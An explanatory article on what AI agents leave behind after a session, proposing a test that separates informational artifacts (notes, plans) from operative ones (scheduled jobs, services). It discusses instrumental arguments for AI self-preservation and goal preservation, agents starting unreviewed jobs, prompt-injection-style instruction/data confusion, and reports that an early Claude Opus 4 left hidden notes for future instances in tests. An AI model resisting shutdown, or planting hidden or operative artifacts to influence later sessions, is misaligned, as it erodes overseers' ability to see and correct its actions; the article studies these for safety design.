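# Informational and operative artifacts left behind by AI agents

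## Agent sessions and what remains after them

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It can return text to a person, as a chatbot does, but it can also edit files, run programs, send messages and start services on other machines. An agent works in sessions, each of which runs from the starting prompt to the point where the surrounding software discards the working context. An artifact is anything the agent made or changed outside the model during the session that still exists at that point.

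Artifacts differ in how they affect the world. An informational artifact, such as a page of notes, has an effect only if a person or a later session reads it and acts on it. An operative artifact, such as a program that a server starts every night, keeps producing effects even if its author never runs again and nobody chooses to read it. A pending artifact, such as a proposed change to a company's code, becomes operative once someone approves it. These are working labels rather than settled terms. They bear on an old argument in AI safety that an agent with lasting goals has a reason to keep itself running. In the best-known example, an agent achieves nothing more once it stops, which isn't true of an agent that has left a working program behind.

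### What ends with a session

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a critical review of research on agents, divides an acting system into the model, the harness, the environment, and the person or institution that delegates authority to it. The harness is the software around the model. It assembles the prompt, provides the tools, handles credentials and retries failed steps. The environment is whatever the system acts on, such as a test machine that can be reset or a bank's live systems.

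At each step the harness sends the model a text, the model replies with an action, and the harness carries out the action and adds the result to the text. This growing text, called the working context, holds the instructions, the files the agent has opened, and the commands it has run with their results. The model has no other record of the session except what it can look up again in its environment.

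A model's weights are the numbers, fixed in training, that turn a context into a next step, and ordinary use doesn't change them. Many sessions can run from the same weights at once without affecting one another. An agent can still do better on a second attempt, but the improvement has to be carried over as text. Zhu and Cai cite Reflexion, an early agent system that kept written feedback on its failures and used it in later attempts with no change to the weights. When a session ends, its context is lost, but the unchanged weights and everything the agent wrote outside the model remain.

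Some products save a session's context and let a user resume the work days later. Such a session has paused rather than ended. If only a transcript on disk survives, which a later session may or may not load, the transcript is an artifact like any other file.

A session may end because the work is complete or because it has reached a limit. *Setting Limits*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's model-testing software, advises capping some combination of time, messages, turns, tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) and cost, since a model can get stuck on a task it has no realistic chance of finishing. ChatBotKit, a company with its own agent platform, presents short time windows as an advantage of its product because an agent that runs out of time starts its next attempt in a new conversation, without its old assumptions, and has to check everything again,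 including the current time. The new conversation clears only the context, so any changes the first attempt made to a database or server are still there when the second begins.

### Five artifacts after a month

Take a constructed example. A company asks a coding agent to find out why its sales report shows wrong totals, and to see that the totals stay right. The session lasts two hours. At its end the agent has left:

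- a notes file, stored with the code, on what it learned about the report;
- a plan for further repairs in the issue tracker, the shared list where the company's programmers keep outstanding work;
- an open pull request, which is a set of code changes offered for inclusion in the main version of the program;
- a nightly scheduled job that recalculates the day's totals and overwrites any that differ;
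- a small web service that supplies the corrected totals to the company's other programs on request.

Nobody starts another session, and thirty days later the notes file is unchanged from the first evening. A programmer may have read it and worked differently as a result, but if no one opened it, it has had no effect. Much the same is true of the plan, but it is in an issue tracker, which people look at as part of their work, so someone is more likely to have acted on it.

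If no one approved the pull request, none of its code has reached the running program, and the surrounding code may have changed too much for the fix to still fit. If a programmer approved it on the third day, the fix has been running for twenty-seven days, unaffected by the agent's absence.

The scheduled job has run about thirty times, each time processing sales made after the agent wrote the script. If the agent's rule for handling a wrong total was sound, the company has a month of correct reports. If the rule was mistaken, the job has repeated the mistake in every run and overwritten the evidence. The web service has been available for about 720 hours and has answered every request that reached it. Other programs may now depend on it. This all assumes that the machines stayed on and the passwords and keys remained valid, which becomes less likely over time.

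The effort that went into an artifact doesn't show any of this. The notes may have taken most of the two hours and the scheduled job five minutes. It also isn't enough that the information behind them was right at the start. Dou, Jia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agents in the Large*, a proposal for designing agents that serve the same user over long periods, that valid context goes stale and procedures that once worked stop fitting. In the example, a stale notes file does harm only when somebody trusts it, while a stale job does harm every time it runs, at two o'clock each morning.

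Of the five, the pull request is closest to how companies have packaged coding agents. Zhu and Cai describe products that accept a task, work on it in an isolated environment and return the changes for a person to review. They think the pattern is important because people now delegate a durable task with a result that others can audit, rather than a turn in a chat. The job and the service in the example don't fit that pattern, because the agent started them itself and nobody reviewed them before they took effect.

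### The argument that agents will seek to persist

*The Basic AI Drives*, by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), is an early statement of the persistence argument and the best known. It was published in a conference volume in February 2008. Omohundro uses the word "drives" for tendencies that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have unless something explicitly counteracts them, and he includes self-protection among these.

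Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a presentation of the paper, gives the example of a chess-playing robot that takes whatever actions are most likely to accomplish its goal. If the robot is turned off or destroyed, it plays no more chess, so any action that allows this scores very low against its goal, and the robot will act strongly to prevent it. The argument does not require the robot to fear death or the designer to have given it a wish to exist. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduces the argument to a single conditional. Its premises are that the goal is to play good chess and that "being turned off means that you play no chess".

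The robot has to compare how much chess it can expect if it stays on with how much it can expect if it is turned off. Its reason to resist being turned off is the difference between the two amounts, and in the example the second amount is zero.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more guarded version of the argument. If an agent has a final goal that extends some way into the future, then in many scenarios it can make the goal more likely to be achieved by being around to act on it. The agent therefore has an instrumental reason to survive, one that derives entirely from the goal. Bostrom claims only that such agents would care about their survival "to some degree" and under a fairly wide range of conditions. He also objects to the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge. People file tax returns to avoid trouble, for example, but nobody would say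 they have a drive to do it.

On either version, survival is a means to a goal, and its value depends on how far into the future that goal extends. An agent whose only aim is to give a correct answer within the next minute gains nothing from existing next week, but one that has to keep a set of accounts correct for ten years could gain a good deal.

Bostrom calls goal-content integrity, an agent's preservation of its present goals, "in a sense even more fundamental than survival". An agent is more likely to work for its present goals in the future if it still has them then, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. He suggests that people find this odd because survival is usually one of their final goals. Software can make exact duplicates of itself, and preserving one particular copy may matter little as long as something with the same goals carries on. *Basic AI drives*, an entry in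 the LessWrong Wiki, describes an extreme case in which the weaker of two AI systems with identical goals destroys itself to leave the stronger in control.

Gallow's later paper *Instrumental Divergence* gives this part of the argument some support. He used decision theory to test whether a wide range of ends favours common means, and found that even an agent with randomly selected desires is biased towards preserving them, as Bostrom had conjectured.

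Short sessions seem to weaken the argument considerably. A coding agent with a two-hour task appears to have a two-hour horizon, and the context in which it pursues the task will disappear whatever it does. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a preprint that treats human override as a cost to almost any goal-directed agent, acknowledges among its limitations that an agent never counts the cost of being stopped if it plans less far ahead than its goal takes to achieve. It says present-day systems may be like this. It also raises the more basic doubt that the "goals" of current models may be personas that the context calls up rather than settled objectives, in which case "the argument's subject does not yet exist". If so, discarding the context also discards the goal.

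This comfort may not last. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith agrees that short-sighted agents are more likely to give up power once they are done with it. But he expects people and institutions to want agents for long-term tasks, such as running factories, because their own objectives are long-term.

Artifacts reopen the question even without any such change in the agents. The company in the example asked for totals that stay right, which depends on what happens after the session. Such requests are ordinary. Dou and colleagues describe a user who wants a report now and the same format in all future reports. The formatting request still applies after the first report is finished, to work that no one has asked for yet. A short session therefore no longer guarantees a short horizon, because a two-hour session can serve a goal that extends years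 beyond it.

But the same artifacts also complicate the inference from having a distant goal to having a reason to survive. If the scheduled job corrects the totals every night, they will still be corrected after the agent is turned off, so the second amount in the comparison is no longer zero. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) considered a similar case, in which a system protects its goals by copying itself or creating proxy agents, which makes the loss of any one of them matter less. He thought such systems would usually still want to preserve themselves, because each would be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. A scheduled job, however, is a proxy with no commitment that could waver. It repeats the steps in its script, even if the company changes its currency and the steps become wrong. Whether an agent could rely on the job instead of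 its own survival would depend on how much new judgement pursuing the goal would require.

### Why "long-running agent" is too coarse

In the persistence argument, an agent is either on or off. In everyday use, people call an agent "long-running" or "persistent" without saying what lasts. Zhu and Cai divide persistence into six kinds and advise reporting on each separately. The six kinds apply to the sales example as follows.

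| Kind of persistence | What lasts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | The state of a conversation from turn to turn | Nothing; it went with the context |
| Task | Work that can pause, resume or continue later | The plan and the open pull request, if someone takes them up |
| Episodic memory | Observations and reflections from earlier encounters | The notes file, if a later session opens it |
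| Skill | Executable procedures learned on earlier tasks | The script behind the nightly job, if a later session reuses it |
| Environmental | A world that stays changed, or goes on changing, out of the agent's view | All five artifacts |
| Authority | Credentials or permission to act after the original interaction | The database access that the job still holds |

An agent can have one of these kinds of persistence without the others. Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, builds a library of programs that it can run again, so its skills persist. Generative Agents, a simulated town of twenty-five characters, gave each character a lasting memory in a persistent world. This persistence gave neither system a standing right to act on anyone's behalf. Zhu and Cai regard durable permission as a different kind of risk from durable memory, because a scheduled agent that can alter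 live systems will eventually encounter policies and people that nobody had in mind when it received the permission. They also find much stronger public evidence on agents that complete bounded tasks than on agents that manage obligations over weeks or months.

How long an agent runs, which is what "long-running" describes, does not determine how long its effects last. Some agents have worked on one complex task for tens of hours without a break. Such a session may leave behind only a text file, while a five-minute session may leave a service that runs for years. Dou and colleagues distinguish a long-horizon task, which involves extended work toward one objective and ends with that objective, from a long-lived setting, in which users, artifacts, decisions and rules outlast any single task.

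Even the six kinds do not fully separate the artifacts in the example. Environmental persistence covers all of them because each changes the environment, so it groups a notes file that nobody has opened with a job that rewrites a database every night. Authority comes closer to dividing them, since the job needs access to the database and the notes need none. But it misses a web service that uses only public data, which needs no special permission yet still answers every request.

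## How to tell an informational artifact from an operative one

An artifact is operative if leaving it in place, rather than deleting it at the end of the session, would change what happens in the world even if the agent that made it never ran again and nobody consulted it. The scheduled job meets this test. The notes file in the sales example is informational because it can affect the world only through a reader.

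Consulting an artifact here means taking in its content and deciding what to do about it, as a person or a language model can. Under the test, no one may do this, but everything else continues. Customers still buy things, and servers still run according to their settings. People may also look at what the artifact produces. For example, a manager who reads a corrected sales report has not consulted the script that corrected it.

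### Running the world forward without the agent

Research on side effects already has a way of comparing two such futures. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) studies reinforcement learning agents, which learn to act so as to collect a numerical reward. A designer who rewards an agent for carrying a box across a room may forget to account for the vase in its path. The paper's method therefore penalizes changes to the surroundings by subtracting from the reward, and it needs a baseline to measure those changes against.

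The obvious baselines for measuring an agent's changes went wrong in experiments. One is the state of the world at the start, which penalizes the agent for changes that would have happened anyway. In a toy restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Under two of the three measures of change tested, an agent with this baseline took the dish off the belt so that nobody could eat it. Another baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. In a test of this baseline, the agent earned its reward by rescuing a vase from a belt. Under most of the penalties, it then put the vase back to break, because the vase would have broken if the agent had not acted.

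The baseline they prefer changes only the agent's last action. It is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing at that one step and had otherwise acted as it did. This still misses delayed effects. If the last action puts a vase on a moving belt, the vase is whole at the moment of comparison. By the time it breaks, the agent has taken further actions and the broken vase is part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues solve this with inaction rollouts, which work as follows:

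1. Take the actual state, with the vase on the belt.
2. Take the baseline state, in which the agent did nothing at the last step and the vase is not on the belt.
3. Run the world forward from each state while the agent does nothing. They define doing nothing as an action with the same effect as turning the agent off for that step.
4. Compare the two sequences. If the vase takes two steps to reach the end of the belt, it is broken after two steps in the first sequence and whole in the second.

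The agent is off in both sequences, so the difference between them comes from what it had already done.

The removal test puts this device to a use that Krakovna and colleagues did not propose, and the formula below does not come from their paper. The second sequence starts from a state without the artifact, instead of one without the last action, and the rule against consulting the artifact applies to both. Write $s$ for the state of the world when the session ends, $a$ for the artifact, and $s \setminus a$ for the same state with the artifact deleted. Let $P_k(s)$ be the probability distribution over states of the rest of the world $k$ steps later, if the author never runs again and nobody consults $a$. Then the effect of the artifact after $k$ steps is

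$$D_k(a) = d\big(P_k(s),\ P_k(s \setminus a)\big)$$

where $d$ is a distance between distributions. A convenient choice is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common.

An artifact is operative if $D_k(a)$ is above zero for some $k$. It is informational if $D_k(a)$ is zero for every $k$ but the artifact would affect someone who read it. "The rest of the world" excludes the artifact and its exact copies. Otherwise a notes file would count as operative because it takes up disk space, and as more operative each time a backup program copied it.

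### The five artifacts under the test

Nobody opens the notes file, so the sales, the totals and the code develop exactly as they would without it, and the distance is zero at every step. Some files load automatically into every new session, but even these have no effect until a model reads them.

The plan in the issue tracker also gives zero, unless the tracker e-mails a reminder when a due date passes. That e-mail goes out in one future and not in the other, so the due date is operative in a small way, but the advice in the plan is still informational.

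The pull request's distance stays at zero until somebody approves it. After that, nobody else has to read the new code for it to take effect. If the company instead had a rule accepting any change that nobody objected to within two weeks, the distance would rise above zero on the fourteenth day without any human decision, and the pull request would have been an operative artifact with a delay from the start.

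The scheduled job shows why the formula compares distributions instead of single outcomes. Suppose the state consists of the sales records and the daily totals, and each total independently has a 10% chance of being wrong. On a night when the total is right, the job changes nothing. The two futures differ only if at least one total so far was wrong. The probability of this after $k$ nights is $1 - 0.9^k$, which is also the total variation distance if the job corrects every error. The distance is 0.10 after one night, 0.52 after a week and 0.96 after thirty nights. A job with a mistaken rule would also produce a distance above zero, because the test detects harmful effects as well as useful ones.

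For the web service, the result depends on the other programs in the company. If they already send it requests, they receive corrected totals in one future and error messages in the other, and the distance rises above zero within the hour. If no program has the service's address yet, it receives no requests and the distance is zero. When programs do use the service, the error messages account for part of the distance, so a large distance can reflect dependence on the service as much as any benefit from it.

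### Choices that affect the result

Total variation distance shows whether two futures differ, but it is a poor guide to how much. A job that certainly altered one total by a cent would score 1, and so would a job that certainly erased the whole database. Krakovna and colleagues found the same problem with an older measure based only on whether the agent can still reach the baseline state. It gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible action, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. In their experiments, an agent under this penalty pushed a box into a corner and could not get it back out, because the safer way of pushing it would have incurred the same penalty. Their replacement, relative reachability, averages how much harder each state has become to reach. For the company, a count of altered records or a sum of money would be more useful than either total variation distance or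 relative reachability.

The choice of $k$ matters too. According to Krakovna and colleagues, an earlier method by Turner and colleagues compared the two rollouts at a single later step, so it missed everything after that step. Krakovna and colleagues instead sum over all later steps, giving less weight to more distant ones. This suits an agent in a toy environment, but it can hide a job scheduled for a year later. If the weight falls by one percent per day, everything from day 365 onwards receives about 2.6 percent of the total. For artifacts, it is safer to look at the distance at each step than to combine the steps into one number.

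Duplicates are a more serious difficulty. If the agent left identical nightly jobs on two machines, deleting either one doesn't change the totals, because the other still corrects them. Each job therefore looks harmless when tested alone, even though deleting both would change a great deal. Artifacts that can substitute for one another have to be tested together, which requires someone to know that the second copy exists.

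The test also has a weakness that Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge in their baseline. If an agent is driving a car along a winding road, doing nothing means a crash, so their penalty would not count coffee the agent spills in the car. Similarly, suppose the sales database went down every morning unless the agent restarted it. Stopping the agent would take the database down in both futures, so the nightly job would seem to have almost no effect.

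Their experiments used a perfect model of the environment to calculate the consequences of inaction. A company has no such model of itself, but it could approximate the test by running two copies of its systems for a few weeks, one with the artifact and one without, or by tracing what starts the artifact and what the artifact can reach. With either method, the company would be trying to estimate the quantity that the formula defines.

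### Artifacts as memory

*Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) examines how an agent's surroundings can serve as its memory. It defines an artifact from the reader's side, as an observation which guarantees that the agent made a different observation earlier. If an agent that observes $o$ must have observed $o'$ earlier, then $o$ is an artifact of $o'$.

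In one example, a woman folds down the corner of a page when she stops reading and unfolds it when she resumes. She can see a folded page, an unfolded page, or something unrelated. She sees the folded page only after she has seen it unfolded, so when she sees the fold, she knows she saw the page unfolded earlier, even if she has forgotten.

The Artifact Reduction Theorem says what this saves. Take a history $H$ of $m$ observations that includes an artifact and the observation it guarantees. There is then a shorter history $H'$, with $m-1$ observations, for which

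$$\mathbb{I}(O_{t+1}; H) = \mathbb{I}(O_{t+1}; H')$$

Here $O_{t+1}$ is the next observation and $\mathbb{I}$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The shorter history is exactly as useful as the longer one for predicting the next observation.

To prove this, Martin and colleagues remove the guaranteed observation from the history. No information is lost, because the remaining entries include the artifact, which determines what the removed observation was. If a history contains several artifacts of different observations, the same step works for each. The proof requires slightly more than the definition states, since the artifact must establish when the earlier observation occurred as well as that it occurred.

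They then tested whether learning agents benefit from artifacts in practice. Simulated agents had to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid and received a reward of 1 each time they reached it. Each cell had its own faint pattern of black and white pixels. The simplest agents had between 16 and 576 adjustable weights for each possible action, and this number was the measure of their memory. Those with fewer weights also saw a smaller patch of the grid, down to four by four pixels. The shortest path to the goal was visible in only one of the grid's two versions.

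Agents with 16 weights earned an average total reward of 6,467 over thirty runs when the path was visible and 184 when it was not. Agents with 64 weights earned 1,921 without the path. Martin and colleagues compare the 16 weights with the 64 and conclude that the path replaced up to 48 weights per action.

Other marks helped less, and the evidence for them is weaker. In one experiment the agent left a fading trail as it moved, although its reward didn't encourage this. Agents with 256 weights and a trail earned 7,599, more than the 6,434 earned by agents with 400 weights and no trail. Martin and colleagues count this as memory moved into the environment. But agents with 256 weights and no trail also beat the larger agents, earning 6,842, so the larger agents' poor performance may explain part of the apparent saving in weights. The comparison between 16 and 64 weights doesn't have this problem.

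All of this concerns informational artifacts. An artifact in this sense is an observation, so something that no agent observes cannot be one, whatever else it does. Martin and colleagues describe their account as purely observational. It does not cover the nightly job, because the job corrects totals that its author will never see, and its value does not depend on what it reveals about the past. Even the notes file fits only loosely, because the definition requires certainty and an agent can write down something false.

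The experimental comparison complements the removal test. It takes away the artifact but keeps the reader, whereas the removal test compares futures with and without the artifact and excludes readers from both. An artifact is informational if it matters only in the experimental comparison, and clutter if it matters in neither.

### From evidence to executable commitments

The closest published counterpart to this distinction is in *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey that draws on 435 works. It covers agents whose behaviour depends on state kept from earlier interactions, whether or not they run continuously. The survey describes each stored item along six axes, including authority (what permits the item to influence an action) and recoverability (whether anyone can reverse its consequences). The most relevant axis here is actionability, which runs from passive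 evidence through preferences, policies and skills to executable commitments.

Ding and colleagues argue that more actionable artifacts carry more risk and so need stronger guarantees before they can take effect. A mistaken lesson in an agent's notes does limited damage, while a corrupted skill can affect the world as soon as the agent calls it. In their assessment, current systems rarely record this difference, and they use the same machinery to store and retrieve advisory notes and procedures with side effects.

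The axis measures something other than the distinction between informational and operative artifacts, though it looks like a graded version of that distinction. Constructed items from the sales example show where the two differ.

| Actionability | Item in the sales example | Does it need a reader? |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A note that the totals went wrong after a software update | Yes |
| Preference | The manager's wish to see totals in euros | Yes |
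| Policy | A rule against changing totals more than a year old | Yes, unless a program enforces it |
| Skill | A script for recalculating a total, kept for later sessions | Yes, a later session has to call it |
| Executable commitment | An undertaking to recalculate the totals every night | No, if a scheduler starts the script; yes, if it wakes an agent |

Actionability describes what a later agent can do with an item. A skill ranks high on this axis because an agent that retrieves it can act on it directly, but it has no effect if no agent retrieves it. We use the removal test to check whether an artifact needs a later agent to have an effect. The survey's axis assumes a later agent because the survey counts a system as always-on only if it can use its stored state for later action, and calls state that nobody reads inert.

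The survey's list of state types comes closer to describing the nightly job, but splits it across four entries. The schedule is trigger state, a record of when an agent should act on its own. The script is a procedural skill, and the job's access to the database is tool and credential state. The corrected totals are external commitments, the survey's term for consequences in the outside world, such as payments, sent messages and deleted files. Ding and colleagues separate these from the agent's own state because the agent often cannot undo them.

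The division is useful for finding faults, since a password can expire while the schedule stays in place. But it has no entry for the working combination, which turns each new trigger into a new external commitment without an agent in between. The trigger state in the survey belongs to an agent that has to judge when to act, whereas a job that starts at two o'clock every morning requires no such judgement. Ding and colleagues name two ways the trigger state can fail: the agent intrudes when it should have held back, or it misses an occasion to help.

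Research on multi-agent systems had a broader idea of an artifact well before language models. Omicini's lecture slides, *Agents & Artifacts*, divide a system into agents, which act on their own initiative, and artifacts, the passive resources that agents build, share and use. *Programming MAS with Artifacts*, by Ricci, Viroli and Omicini, describes artifacts as devices that provide a function or service while the system runs. Together, these descriptions cover both the notes file and the web service. The nightly job fits less well because it is too mechanical to be an agent, but it is hardly passive, since it acts every night without anyone using it.

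### Whether a scheduled job is only text

One objection to the distinction is that both kinds of artifact are text that has no effect until something reads it. A scheduled job consists of a line giving a time and a command, together with a script, and nothing happens until a scheduler reads the line and another program interprets the script. On this view, the removal test separates the job from the notes file only because it removes people and models as readers but leaves the programs that read text running.

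The objection is right that the job needs an interpreter, but the two cases differ in how much discretion the interpreter has. The scheduler starts the command at two o'clock and cannot judge whether the command still makes sense. A programmer who opens the notes, or within limits a language model, can follow them, reject them or decide to look into the matter later. What happens next therefore depends on the reader's judgement as well as on the text.

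An unreliable scheduler makes an operative artifact less effective but doesn't make it informational, because unreliability is different from discretion. If the server is down at two o'clock, a job scheduled for then doesn't run, but no person or agent has decided against running it.

Whether an artifact is operative depends on its surroundings as well as its contents. If somebody copies the script to a laptop with no schedule on it, the same text does nothing until a person runs it. An informational artifact can also become operative. Suppose the notes file has a line giving the largest error the company is willing to ignore, and a programmer makes the nightly job read the figure from that line. The line is now operative, though its text hasn't changed, and the rest of the file is still informational. A classification is therefore complete only when it names the conditions, for example that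 the job is operative on this server, with the scheduler on and a valid password.

Philosophers of technology have reached a similar view of physical objects. In *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Artifacts*, Heersmink (2013) separates artifacts that help people with cognitive tasks, such as maps and notebooks, from those with practical functions, such as hammers. When he leaves a rented DVD on his desk as a reminder to return it, for example, the disc works as a memory aid, although nobody designed it as one and nothing about it has changed. Heersmink concludes that an artifact's kind depends on how it is used. His division differs from the one between informational and operative artifacts, since hammers and notebooks both need a user. But it supports the same reply to the objection, which is that an artifact's kind can depend on its circumstances and still be a matter of fact.

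Whether an artifact is operative is also separate from whether it is permitted to be. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that revise their own stored state, uses the term "activation authority" for the right of a stored object to influence a later decision or action, and distinguishes it from permission to store the object. A system may keep a document without being entitled to treat it as an instruction, and the document may have no influence until a later step retrieves or loads it. Activation authority concerns which objects ought to have influence, whereas the removal test detects which ones do. If the company withdraws its approval of the nightly job but forgets to change the password, the job loses its authority but remains just as operative.

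The distinction between informational and operative artifacts is a matter of degree, because discretion is too. An instruction to recalculate yesterday's total and correct any error could appear in a notes file that nobody has to open, a task that a manager has assigned to a programmer, the prompt of an agent that a scheduler starts every night, or the code of a script. The programmer is more likely to act on it than someone who happens to read the notes, the agent will probably act on it every night, and the script leaves no room for a decision.

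The scheduled agent is a hard case because the test gives two answers. If the rule against consulting the artifact applies to the new session, the scheduler starts a session in which no model may read the prompt, and the totals stay the same. If the rule exempts that session, the totals change. The answers differ because the schedule is operative and starts a session whether or not anyone is paying attention, while the instruction has no effect until a model reads it.

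How close this comes to a script depends on how often the model complies and on why it sometimes doesn't. Suppose it carries out the instruction on 95 nights out of 100. If the other five are random failures, the arrangement is a less reliable script. But if the model stopped on those nights because the company had changed its currency and the old calculation no longer applied, it was using judgement, which a script doesn't have.

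## Notes, plans and messages that need a reader

A note affects the world only if a reader, human or machine, acts on it. The file has to survive until the reader finds it. The reader then has to accept its claims or instructions and be able to act on them. A programmer who learns from the notes that the sales totals are wrong can't correct the totals without access to the database.

If each probability assumes that the earlier steps went well, the chance that a note has any effect is the product

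$$P = p_{\text{survive}} \times p_{\text{arrive}} \times p_{\text{find}} \times p_{\text{accept}} \times p_{\text{act}}$$

Suppose that, over thirty days of the sales example, the company also runs coding agents on its program most days, and the surrounding software loads one file into every session. Programmers read the notes and the plan. The figures are invented only to show how the links combine.

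| Link | Notes file | Plan in the issue tracker | Auto-loaded file |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text survives | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| A reader arrives | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| The reader finds it | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| The reader believes or obeys it | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| The reader can act on it | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Product | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

Making one link certain divides the overall probability by that link's old probability. Perfect storage would raise the notes file's chance only from 5.3% to 5.6%, but if every reader found the file, its chance would rise to 27%. Finding is likely to be the weakest link for any file that nobody has a routine reason to open. The plan has a different weakness, because programmers see it in the tracker but have their own priorities and may disagree with it.

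More readers help, up to a limit. If $n$ people arrive independently and each has a chance $q$ of finding, accepting and acting on the note, the probability that at least one of them does so is

$$P_n = p_{\text{survive}}\,\big(1-(1-q)^n\big)$$

For the notes file, $q$ is 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.112, and ten readers bring the total to 66%. The total can't exceed 95%, the chance that the file survives, however many readers there are. The calculation also assumes that readers are independent, which is optimistic for language models, since ten sessions of one model that start from the same files may all overlook the same note.

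### How the chain shortens for a language model

A person opens a file out of need or curiosity, but a language model session starts with whatever the harness puts in its context. If the harness always includes a certain file, every new session reads it. Developers train models to follow instructions, which makes a session more likely to act on instructions in the file, and the tools it has for its own task are often enough to carry them out.

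OpenClaw is an open-source program that connects an AI agent to messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Discord. Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University, runs several OpenClaw agents, and its page *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes the plain-text files that shape their behaviour. AGENTS.md is the operating manual, with rules on when to speak, how to keep notes and what is unsafe. SOUL.md sets out the agent's personality, values and style. The agent can edit any of its files. About every thirty minutes, it also receives a wake-up call, known as a heartbeat, so that it can check e-mail or do maintenance when nobody is talking to it.

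According to OpenClaw's *System prompt*, a page of the program's documentation, the software builds a new prompt for each run roughly as follows:

1. It gathers current facts, such as which tools the agent has and whether it is running in a sandbox (a closed-off environment).
2. It writes fixed sections, including guidance on tools, a short safety reminder and a list of available skills.
3. It adds the workspace files, among them AGENTS.md, SOUL.md, HEARTBEAT.md and a long-term summary called MEMORY.md. By default it cuts each file at 12,000 characters and all of them together at 60,000.
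4. It appends the parts that change often, such as details of the messaging channel and the heartbeat instructions.

Bau Lab gives two accounts of how SOUL.md reaches the agent. In one, the file is already in the prompt, and in the other, the agent opens it because of an instruction in AGENTS.md. OpenClaw lists it among the files loaded into the prompt automatically. The practical difference is small, because a single automatically loaded line can lead the agent to open any number of other files.

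Daily logs stay in a separate folder, and on an ordinary turn the model sees them only if it searches for them, though the software can add recent ones when a user starts or resets a conversation. Bau Lab explains that the agents periodically review these logs and copy the important parts into MEMORY.md. A copied sentence keeps its wording, but the model can now see it without searching for it. Chen and colleagues warn that success in one task is evidence that a stored item is useful, not permission to use it more widely.

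If a session adds a line to HEARTBEAT.md asking for yesterday's sales total to be checked and any error corrected, a harness with a thirty-minute heartbeat will put that line before a model 48 times a day, without anyone having to decide to open the file. The line is almost a standing order, but the model can misread it, judge it out of date or refuse. OpenClaw's own safety reminder has the same limit because it is also text in the prompt. OpenClaw calls the reminder advisory and recommends approvals, sandboxing and tool restrictions where an operator needs real enforcement.

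The line can also be missing from the prompt. The software may cut it when the file is too large. If an operator turns heartbeats off, normal runs omit HEARTBEAT.md. Helper agents receive only AGENTS.md and a file about tools. An agent that wanted to influence later sessions would therefore care where it wrote, so the location of a note is informative when a model leaves hidden notes for future instances of itself, as an early Claude Opus 4 did in tests.

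### Whether the model takes a note as information or as an order

A later session could read "correct any wrong totals" as a record of what an earlier session intended or as an instruction to follow now. Developers try to settle this by ranking the sources of instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company gives each instruction an authority level so that a model can resolve conflicts between OpenAI, developers and users. An early version, quoted in the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, ranked tools lowest and told models to treat instructions in file attachments and tool outputs as information. That rule covers a notes file that a session opens with a tool. If the harness instead copies the notes into the system prompt, where developers put their own instructions, they carry much more authority.

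Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, proposed a formal measure of how well models keep the two apart. They treat a model $g$ as a function of two texts, an instruction part and a data part. Take a task $s$, some data $d$, and a probe $x$, which is a short unrelated request. The separation score is

$$\mathrm{sep}_p(g) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,d,x)\sim p}\; \mathcal{D}\big(g(s,\,x+d),\; g(s+x,\,d)\big)$$

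Here $p$ is the distribution from which the three texts come, $+$ joins two texts, and $\mathcal{D}$ measures how much two distributions of outputs differ. The formula compares the model's outputs when the probe is in the data with its outputs when the probe is among the instructions. A model that simply joined its two inputs would score zero because it would behave identically in both cases, while one that never obeyed its data would score high because its outputs would differ greatly.

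Nobody can calculate this exactly, because the set of possible outputs is too large. Zverev and colleagues therefore gave each probe a witness, a word that is very likely to appear if the model carries out the probe and very unlikely to appear otherwise. In one item, the model must judge whether a text about a product launch is positive or negative, and the text ends with a request to say what a group of crows is called. If "murder" appears in the answer, the model has followed the request in the data.

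For item $i$, let $w_i$ be the witness, $y_i^{\mathrm I}$ the output with the probe among the instructions, and $y_i^{\mathrm D}$ the output with the probe in the data. The practical version of the score is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{sep}}(g) = \frac{\#\{i : w_i \in y_i^{\mathrm I} \text{ and } w_i \notin y_i^{\mathrm D}\}}{\#\{i : w_i \in y_i^{\mathrm I}\}}$$

Suppose a model carries out 80 of 100 probes when they appear among the instructions, and 60 of those 80 when they appear in the data. It treated instructions and data differently for the other 20 of those 80, so its separation is 25%. Its utility, the share of probes it carried out when it was supposed to, is 80%.

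The original results, on 9,160 items, are now history, but they show how much depended on the prompt.

| Method | GPT-4: separation | GPT-4: utility | Seven open models: separation | Seven open models: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 20.8% | 83.3% | 37.5% | 67.8% |
| Best of several written templates | 95.3% | 96.6% | 52.6% | 62.3% |
| Automatically optimized prompt | not tested | not tested | 44.7% | 69.9% |
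| Further training | not tested | not tested | 95.5% | 50.0% |

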